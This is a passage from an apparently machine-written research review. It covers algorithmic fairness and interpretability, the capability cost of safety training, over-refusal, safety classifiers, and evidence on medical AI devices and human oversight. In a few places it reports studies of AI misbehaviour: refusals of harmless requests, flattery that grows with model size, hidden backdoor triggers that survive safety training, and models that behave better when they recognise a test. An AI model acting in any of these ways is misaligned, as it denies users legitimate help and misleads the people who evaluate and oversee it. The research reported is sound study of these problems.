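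Employers and lenders in the US may be unable to copy the method because separate cut-offs explicitly take race or sex into account. Laufer and colleagues explain that this can itself be grounds for a discrimination claim. Employers and lenders may instead have to find a single model that is fairer to begin with.

### Model multiplicity

Retraining a model on a slightly different sample often yields one that is about as accurate but produces different decisions in some individual cases, which researchers call model multiplicity. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's, and some of these models may be much fairer than others.

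This matters in US discrimination law. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes a three-step test. A claimant first shows that an apparently neutral practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group. The employer can reply that the practice serves an important business need. The claimant must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. If equally accurate and fairer models are common, an employer can't easily defend a disparity as necessary for accuracy. Some legal scholars therefore argue that companies should have to look for such models before they deploy one, a duty that *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) also discusses. According to Laufer and colleagues, several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for such models by late 2024.

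Developers have to search deliberately for fairer models. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found that models drawn at random from the Rashomon set were much less fair than the fairest ones in it. They also found that, with a large dataset and a small tolerance for lost accuracy, the average model in the set loses the full amount allowed. This happens because the number of possible models grows rapidly with the number of decisions changed. For example, there are roughly 30 billion times as many ways to change ten decisions out of 1,000 as to change five. A company that tolerates a one-point loss in accuracy should therefore be ready to lose the full point. Their set also includes every possible pattern of decisions, some of which no ordinary training method would produce, so it may overstate what a real search could find.

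Laufer and colleagues asked when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 250 in the first group and 200 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve 50% of the first group and 40% of the second. Equalizing those rates means changing at least 50 decisions, which lowers accuracy to at most 95%. Any model less accurate than that has an alternative that approves both groups at the same rate and makes no more mistakes. Laufer and colleagues proved a general version of this result and concluded that few real models are accurate enough for the trade-off to be unavoidable. But constructing the alternative requires knowing who will repay, so their proof, like the proof that accurate and robust image classifiers exist, doesn't show how to find such a model.

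Finding the fairest model at a given accuracy is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with full information about its applicants could still come close to the fairest model. They also tested a simple search, retraining a model on up to 100 random resamplings of a standard dataset and each time keeping the version with the smallest disparity on separate data. Trying more versions reduced the average disparity on new data without making the model less useful to the firm.

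A more serious limit is that fairness on known data may not last. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) warns that an alternative model chosen for its fairness on a fixed population may discriminate more once in use. The problem is worse in court, where no unseen data remain to test the alternative on. A claimant can almost always construct a model that beats the company's on the existing records, if only by memorising them. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative could reasonably have been expected to do better on future applicants.

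### Rudin's case for readable models

Some models in a Rashomon set may also be simple enough for a person to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use such models wherever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. The usual alternative is to keep an opaque model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. If the explanation agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person relying on it doesn't know which cases those are.

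Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of earlier offences, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. The best-known example is a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years for male defendants aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On the Florida data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

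Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that three rules can match the best opaque model. Rudin's better evidence is that interpretable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods. Complexity can even reduce accuracy in use when it requires more data entry. If clerks enter 130 items per form and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

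The program that found the three rules minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Limiting the number of rules can't improve the fit to the training data, for the same reason that a fairness rule can't. Rudin argues that readable models help people correct the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could interpret the results, find faults in the data and reprocess it.

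Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. In the version of this rule in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the organisation using the opaque model would have to prove that no such alternative exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither proposal requires anyone to give up accuracy, so their effect depends on how often an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one.

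### Tables, images and text

Whether interpretability costs accuracy depends on the kind of data. A column in a table already has a meaning, but a single pixel has almost none, so a network has to build its own features from pixels, and these may not match any human concept. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a major advantage on images, though some interpretability can be built into them without losing accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds that deep networks are generally best where data are plentiful. It describes additive models as competitive on tables, especially small ones. These models add up a separate contribution from each column, so a person can see how each column affected the result.

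In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of interpretable methods, testing 16 on 216 real datasets. Boosted additive models and methods that search for a short formula did best at predicting numbers, while no method led consistently at sorting cases into two classes. Methods that search hard for a very simple model took much longer to train, so interpretability may require more training time even where it doesn't reduce accuracy. Billa and colleagues did not test opaque models, but they cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

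Rankings that include opaque models are less favourable to interpretable models. In the *TabArena* (2025) benchmark, neural networks and large collections of decision trees take the top places. However, its ratings reflect how often one model beats another, and a model can win often by tiny margins. *XNNTab* (2025) gives a better idea of the margin. It reports that its interpretable neural network matched XGBoost, a leading opaque method, on two datasets and fell slightly below it on three. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that large models pretrained on many tables now often surpass methods like XGBoost, and they are harder to interpret. Rudin's claim of near-equal accuracy predates these models.

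### Language models built to be readable

Each part of an ordinary language model is involved in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to untangle these computations by forcing most of the model's weights, the numbers that connect its parts, to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, then removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed a simple task. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the part that remained when they did the same to an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

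One such circuit determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections, and the researchers could describe what it does step by step. Another circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar capability.

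Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Making a sparse model larger improves the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can understand many of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

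Two designs from 2026 lose much less accuracy by making only the last step readable. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built models that form each prediction mainly from a few prototypes, each tied to a cluster of similar training passages. For models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, average scores were either higher than those of ordinary models with matching designs or at most 2.5 points lower. Because the designs matched, this is a fairly clean measure of the loss.

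Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits its internal state just before the output into

$$\bar{h}=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat{k}$ comes from about 33,000 concepts with human labels, $\hat{u}$ from concepts that the model found for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. The output layer is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of each possible word. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Those models also differ from it in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability.

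Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and concluded that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. This is hard to judge because the module took up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling. That difference handicaps the small models and, as the researchers acknowledge, makes improvement with scale look faster than it is.

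Both designs leave the main network opaque. A user can see that a concept raised the score of a word, but not how the network decided that the concept applied. In Steerling, about 88% of the measured contribution to predictions passes through concepts, but that includes concepts without human labels, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one. Stricter designs force every prediction to pass only through labelled concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduces performance, and that developers recover some of it by letting other information through, which leaves more of the prediction unexplained.

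## Does safety training make language models less capable?

Safety training often lowers a language model's scores on other tasks, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the method. In one experiment, a crude method cut average accuracy on hard reasoning tests by 31 percentage points. A newer method made two small models safer while lowering their scores by no more than three points on any of seven general tests. Most of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than today's leading ones.

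### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what developers give up to make an AI system behave safely and as intended. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the AI forum LessWrong, includes extra development time and computing as well as lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a total loss of performance, where people must choose between an unaligned system and none.

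Most papers measure only the lost performance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the model's weights before and after safety training, and $\Phi$ is its score on general tests. The result can be positive, zero or negative. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which settles the question before anyone has measured anything. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, not assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

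The best-known early measurements come from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and a training program adjusted the language model to earn higher predicted ratings. Scores on several public tests fell. The researchers then mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text and recovered most of the loss. These are results for the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

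| Test (score out of 100) | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the text doubled the length of the RLHF stage, but it still took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. On prompts like those customers sent, evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Only about 18% of those prompts resembled the question-answering and classification tasks in public tests, so whether InstructGPT lost performance depends on which tasks count.

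In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how a 3-billion-parameter model's abilities changed during training. As the model's predicted human rating rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined too. A developer can stop training at any point, and so can choose among a range of trade-offs between the rating and these abilities.

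### Why safety training damages other skills

A language model uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another. Let $u$ be the change that one step of safety training makes to the weights, and let $g$ be the gradient for some other skill, the direction of change that would improve it fastest. For a small step,

$$\text{change in the skill's loss}\approx-\langle g,u\rangle.$$

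The inner product $\langle g,u\rangle$ is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two weights, and a safety step lowers the first by 3 units and raises the second by 4. If another skill improves when the first weight rises and doesn't depend on the second, the step makes that skill worse. If safety and the other skill depended on different weights, the step would not harm that skill.

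Sun and colleagues call this interference one important cause of the tax among several. Poorly chosen training data and badly calibrated refusals can also lower scores.

Further training can interfere with a model's existing abilities even when it isn't about safety. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on human preferences for safe answers and another on preferences for helpful ones. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the original model scored 75.4%, the safety-trained copy 62.6% and the helpfulness-trained copy 60.0%. The helpfulness-trained copy also gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests in one test, up from 7.5%. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B in the same two ways, its mathematics score fell by less than 1.5 points each time. Much of what papers call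 an alignment tax may therefore come from careless further training of any kind, and some models are more vulnerable to it than others.

### A geometric account

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to turn this picture into a theory. A model's internal state while processing text is a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space, $v$, and each capability to another, and that training can shift the state by a distance of at most $B$. The tax rate is

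$$\tau=\|P_C v\|^2,$$

where $P_C v$ is the part of the safety direction that lies in the space spanned by the capability directions. The rate is 0 if safety is at right angles to every capability and 1 if it lies wholly within their space.

The main result gives the trade-off frontier for one capability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety. If the capability changes by $\Delta_C$, the largest possible gain in safety is

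$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

In the two-weight example, $\cos\alpha=-0.6$ and $\sin\alpha=0.8$, so the tax rate is 0.36. A developer can get $0.8B$ of safety, or 80% of the maximum, without changing the capability. Getting the remaining 20% reduces the capability by $0.6B$.

The tax rate is flawed, however, because squaring $\cos\alpha$ removes its sign. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are connected, but not whether improving safety raises or lowers capability. If $\cos\alpha$ were $+0.6$, the rate would still be 0.36, but the largest gain in safety would come with a capability gain of $0.6B$. Young describes a rate of 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but by the paper's own equation, that is true only when the two directions are opposed.

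Young also divides the tax rate into two parts. One reflects real overlap between tasks and remains however large the model is. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for example, both require a writer to model the reader's beliefs and choose an emotionally effective framing. The other part arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If the features point in random directions, this part averages $m'/d$, where $m'$ is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 400 such capabilities, it would fall from 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions to 0.025 in one with 16,000. But if $m'$ grows as fast as $d$, this part does not shrink as models get larger.

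Young ran no experiments. The paper proposes measuring how much capability safety training removes on each task in models of different sizes, to see which losses shrink as models grow and which level off. Its equations apply to small changes and average inputs, and Young expects safety against deliberate attacks to reduce capability more.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects them. They trained copies of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, with five passes through the data. Each response in the DirectRefusal set was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in the SafeChain set included a long chain of thought.

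| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test but lowered its accuracy to below what it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Capability training also reduced safety, since reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

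DirectRefusal plausibly had its effect because 1,000 examples with very little reasoning taught the model to reason less about everything. But length can't be the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Huang and colleagues suspect that it matters how closely the training examples resemble the model's own writing. SafeChain's examples came from a model related to the DeepSeek model they also tested, and the DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on a test of graduate-level science, though it gained little safety. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on the same test with SafeChain and became no safer.

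Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the safety stage contained only harmful questions. OpenAI had shown three years earlier that mixing in other text prevents much of the loss in capability.

### Methods that shrink the loss

The simplest remedy is to average the weights of the model before and after alignment training. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before and $\theta$ the weights after, the combined model has weights

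$$(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Lin and colleagues compared this with early stopping, penalties for moving far from the original weights, and several other methods. All of them reduced the loss of skills, but also gave up some of the gain in human ratings. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every case. It did even better when they chose a separate $\alpha$ for the early, middle and late layers. Applied to Zephyr-7B, a model that already had alignment training, the layered version raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and also slightly raised the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred. Lin and colleagues say that their method doesn't eliminate the tax.

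A more direct remedy is to remove the harmful part of each safety step. In the two-weight example, that means leaving the first weight alone and changing only the second. Niu and colleagues do this for each layer of a network. They run 1,000 general examples through the model and record the inputs to each layer as a matrix $K$. They then restrict the safety change $\Delta$ to directions for which

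$$\Delta K=0,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad(W+\Delta)K=WK.$$

The layer, with weights $W$, therefore gives the same output as before on those examples. In practice, the outputs match only approximately, because the method ignores directions that the examples barely use.

With this method, Llama 3 8B scored 76.4% on the mathematics test, slightly above its original 75.4%, and its rate of harmful answers on one safety test fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. The largest loss on the seven general tests was 2.9 points, on instruction following. Ordinary safety training had lowered the mathematics score by 12.9 points, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the projection may not explain the whole improvement. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers ran the same training procedure without the projection, which made the model safe but badly damaged its general skills. Some trade-off remained even with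 the projection. When they built $K$ from a larger number of general examples, the model kept more of its skills but became less safe, because fewer directions were left for safety training to use.

Other methods change the model less. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) train only on the words in a response that matter for safety. They use just 100 harmful examples and report minimal losses on five general tests. Training on less data can also help, even without a special method. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B on a full set of helpfulness preferences lowered its general score by 5.4 points and raised its alignment score by 3.8. Training on a random subset lowered the general score by only 2.1 points and still raised the alignment score by 3.2.

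AI systems can now search for such methods themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a 2026 experiment for Anthropic in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested training methods for small open models. Each agent worked on one of ten failures, such as deception, flattery or leaking private information. A method's score on each of several safety tests was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that it closed. Its overall score was an average of these, calculated so that failing any one test gave zero.

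The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Their best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had addressed. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods while the researchers could not, and their best result came from about 150 attempts. The human results do show that capability loss is a real obstacle, since for three of the seven failures no human proposal both preserved general skills and improved safety on every test.

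The experiment is weaker evidence that the agents' methods don't reduce capability. A method failed the capability check only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on some general test lay entirely below the original model's. For example, on a test of 500 questions where the original model scores 70%, each interval extends about 4 points either way, so a method that lowered the score by 7 points could still pass.

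### Over-refusal and safety filters

General tests also miss over-refusal, a common side effect of safety training in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. A mathematics test contains no such requests, so a model can keep its score and still become annoying to use. A safety test made up only of harmful requests misses the problem too, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

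Over-refusal was severe in some early models. *TrustLLM*, a 2024 comparison of 16 language models, found that the smallest version of Llama 2 refused 57% of the harmless prompts in one test. Over-refusal remains a problem where training data are scarce. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested several ways to train a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language, but no version was at once safe, helpful and fluent. Training on example answers produced a model that was safe but refused too many harmless requests. Training on preferences between answers made its refusals more accurate, but an AI judge rated about 95% of its responses to harmful prompts as low-quality Hausa.

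Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate filter that checks requests and answers. Sun and colleagues point out that such checks always slow a system down. Unlike training, which is done once, a filter uses computing on every request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one set of filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model into harmful answers from 86% to 4.4%. But the system needed 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of real users' requests.

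Both the added computing and the extra refusals have since fallen. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers describe a system in which a detector that needs very little computing monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes only suspicious cases to a larger filter. This took about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run a large filter on everything. The system refused 500 of every million requests in real traffic (0.05%), compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million under the earlier system.

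### Can safety training make a model more useful?

Some alignment researchers argue that the tax can be negative, meaning that the same training makes a model both safer and more capable. Their main example is RLHF. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test, and made things up about half as often when asked to work from a given text. Companies adopted RLHF because customers preferred the results. The effect may also grow with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which RLHF lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

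If the argument is right, it also affects whether developers adopt safety techniques. Ouyang and colleagues warn that developers may not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, meaning one that makes models much less capable, and that a tax gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. Competition alone would lead developers to adopt a technique with a negative tax, which makes models more capable.

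One objection is that RLHF combines two kinds of training. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, while teaching it to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but less useful to some users. A model given both kinds of training can outperform one given neither, even if the refusal training reduces performance. To measure that reduction, a developer would have to compare the finished model with one trained only to follow instructions. A safety requirement, like a fairness rule, also can't raise the best score achievable without it.

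Another objection is that models better at following instructions are also better at following bad ones. When researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Critics add that human raters can penalise only behaviour they recognise as bad, so training on their ratings may leave subtler problems in place. Even if a safety technique makes AI more useful on average, a careless developer may be able to copy the useful part and leave out the rest.

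The negative-tax argument is most convincing when unsafe behavior also makes a model less useful, as when it invents facts. It is weakest when the user wants exactly what the developer wants to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon.

### Are more capable models more trustworthy?

*TrustLLM* found that models that were better at ordinary tasks also tended to score better on trustworthiness. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined such correlations in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests into a capability score, then checked how closely that score correlated with results on each safety test across many models. For some safety tests, the correlation was so close that they were largely measuring capability. For instance, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions rewards general knowledge. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean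 presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

Later results vary with the type of risk. Canale's review of published trends reports that larger models estimate their own confidence more accurately, but are often more inclined to flatter users and easier to corrupt with poisoned training data. On one test of honesty, more capable models had more factual knowledge but were no more honest about it. Results can also differ within a single family of models. As Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images and text, grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, one kind of error fell from 28% to 5% while a form of flattery about images rose from 72% to 95%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with between 3 and 235 billion parameters and found that the largest were not the safest. The top three included one with 20 billion, though all three were reasoning models.

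Canale also measured how the effort needed to correct a failure grows with model size. For one set of text classifiers, the computing needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. In a separate test with language models, general safety training failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour at four of the five model sizes.

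Safety tests may also overstate how safe the most capable models are. Canale cites evidence that larger models are better at telling a test from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

Even where capability and safety do rise together, the correlation doesn't show that safety is free. Companies with the most money and the best researchers can spend more on capability and on safety, so their models may lead on both even if safety training costs each of them something. Here is an invented example with two companies, scored out of 100:

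| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, before safety training | 92 | 60 |
| Large company, released version | 90 | 95 |
| Small company, before safety training | 71 | 45 |
| Small company, released version | 70 | 55 |

Both companies gave up some capability for safety, and the safer model gave up more. Someone who compares only the released versions may conclude that there is no trade-off, because the more capable model is also much safer. Measuring the capability lost to safety training requires versions of the same model from before and after that training, and outsiders usually see only the released version. Experiments on small open models are therefore more informative about this loss than any ranking of finished products.

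## Do trustworthiness measures reduce harm in use?

Few studies have tested whether trustworthiness measures reduce harm. Most studies show only that a measure improves a property of a system, such as robustness or fairness. Evidence about effects in use comes mainly from medicine and hiring. Manufacturers have recalled AI medical devices less often when a clinical study supports them, though the study may not be the reason. People usually make better decisions with AI than alone, but their oversight often makes a good AI system less accurate. A New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring tools has had little visible effect.

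### From a better property to less harm

A trustworthiness measure reduces risk only if it improves a property such as explainability, the improvement makes harm less likely or less severe, and users don't undo the gain. Suppose a hospital adds explanations to a tool that reads scans. Doctors can now see why the tool flagged a scan, so the tool is more explainable. Patients benefit only if the explanations help doctors catch the tool's mistakes. If the explanations lead doctors to trust the tool more and check its results less, patients may be worse off.

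Research has concentrated on the properties of trustworthy AI. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. It distinguished the values designers intend, the values they build into a system, and the results people see in practice, and found that the papers often emphasised technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions.

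The same gap exists in medicine, where harm is easier to count than in most fields. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health in 28 of those trials, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or ability to function in only three. The count may miss some trials, because the researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries.

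### Clinical validation and recalls

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a trial on patients, so researchers can compare devices that have clinical validation with devices that don't.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among the recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against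 about 2 for those with it. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 43% came within a year of clearance, which is consistent with the idea that testing would have helped.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, and their recalled devices were more likely to lack validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more devices, so more users can find the faults. The study adjusted for whether a company was public, but not for how widely hospitals used each device.

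In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and reported raw recall rates. They also estimated the risk of recall within a year for a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, holding its other features constant.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year risk for a typical device |
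|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

The raw recall rate was three times as high without a clinical study, but the adjusted risk was only about a third higher. Each of the three estimates is very uncertain, ranging from below 2% to above 12%. The gap may have shrunk partly because the statistical model pulls weak effects towards zero, and partly because of differences in hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software.

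Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A careful company may recall a device before it hurts anyone, and a harmful device may stay on sale if nobody monitors it. Based on the two studies, untested devices probably have more faults, but we can't infer from them how many injuries a clinical study prevents.

Ren and colleagues also found that many problems arose from how people used the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of use-related problems. A device that passes a clinical study can still cause harm in a clinic where staff use it differently.

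### Human oversight

Many safety plans rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers put the results on a common scale called Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

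$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score together}-\text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

People working with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g=-0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people working with AI would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

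The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, combining them beat both ($g=0.46$). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance ($g=-0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

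Some arithmetic shows how hard it is to improve on an accurate system. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $w$ the share of its wrong answers that an overseer corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that the overseer spoils. Oversight raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,w>a\,s.$$

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the overseer wrongly changes 5% of its right answers, the overseer has to correct more than 45% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the overseer still wrongly changes 5% of its right answers, even correcting every wrong answer would not make up for the errors the overseer adds. As AI improves, it becomes harder for overseers to raise accuracy unless they improve too.

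But this counts every mistake equally. If the mistakes an overseer corrects are ten times as harmful as those the overseer introduces, correcting half of the 99% accurate system's errors is just enough to reduce harm. Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance, not the severity of errors, so their results don't rule out a safety benefit from oversight that lowers average accuracy.

The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the task was to choose among fixed options ($g=-0.27$). It seemed to help when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image ($g=0.19$), though that estimate rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues think it is more promising to give people and AI separate parts of the task,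 but only three experiments did so.

Doctors who use language models can have the same difficulty. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians a language model and left others with conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, of the 50 physicians, those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

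### Over-reliance

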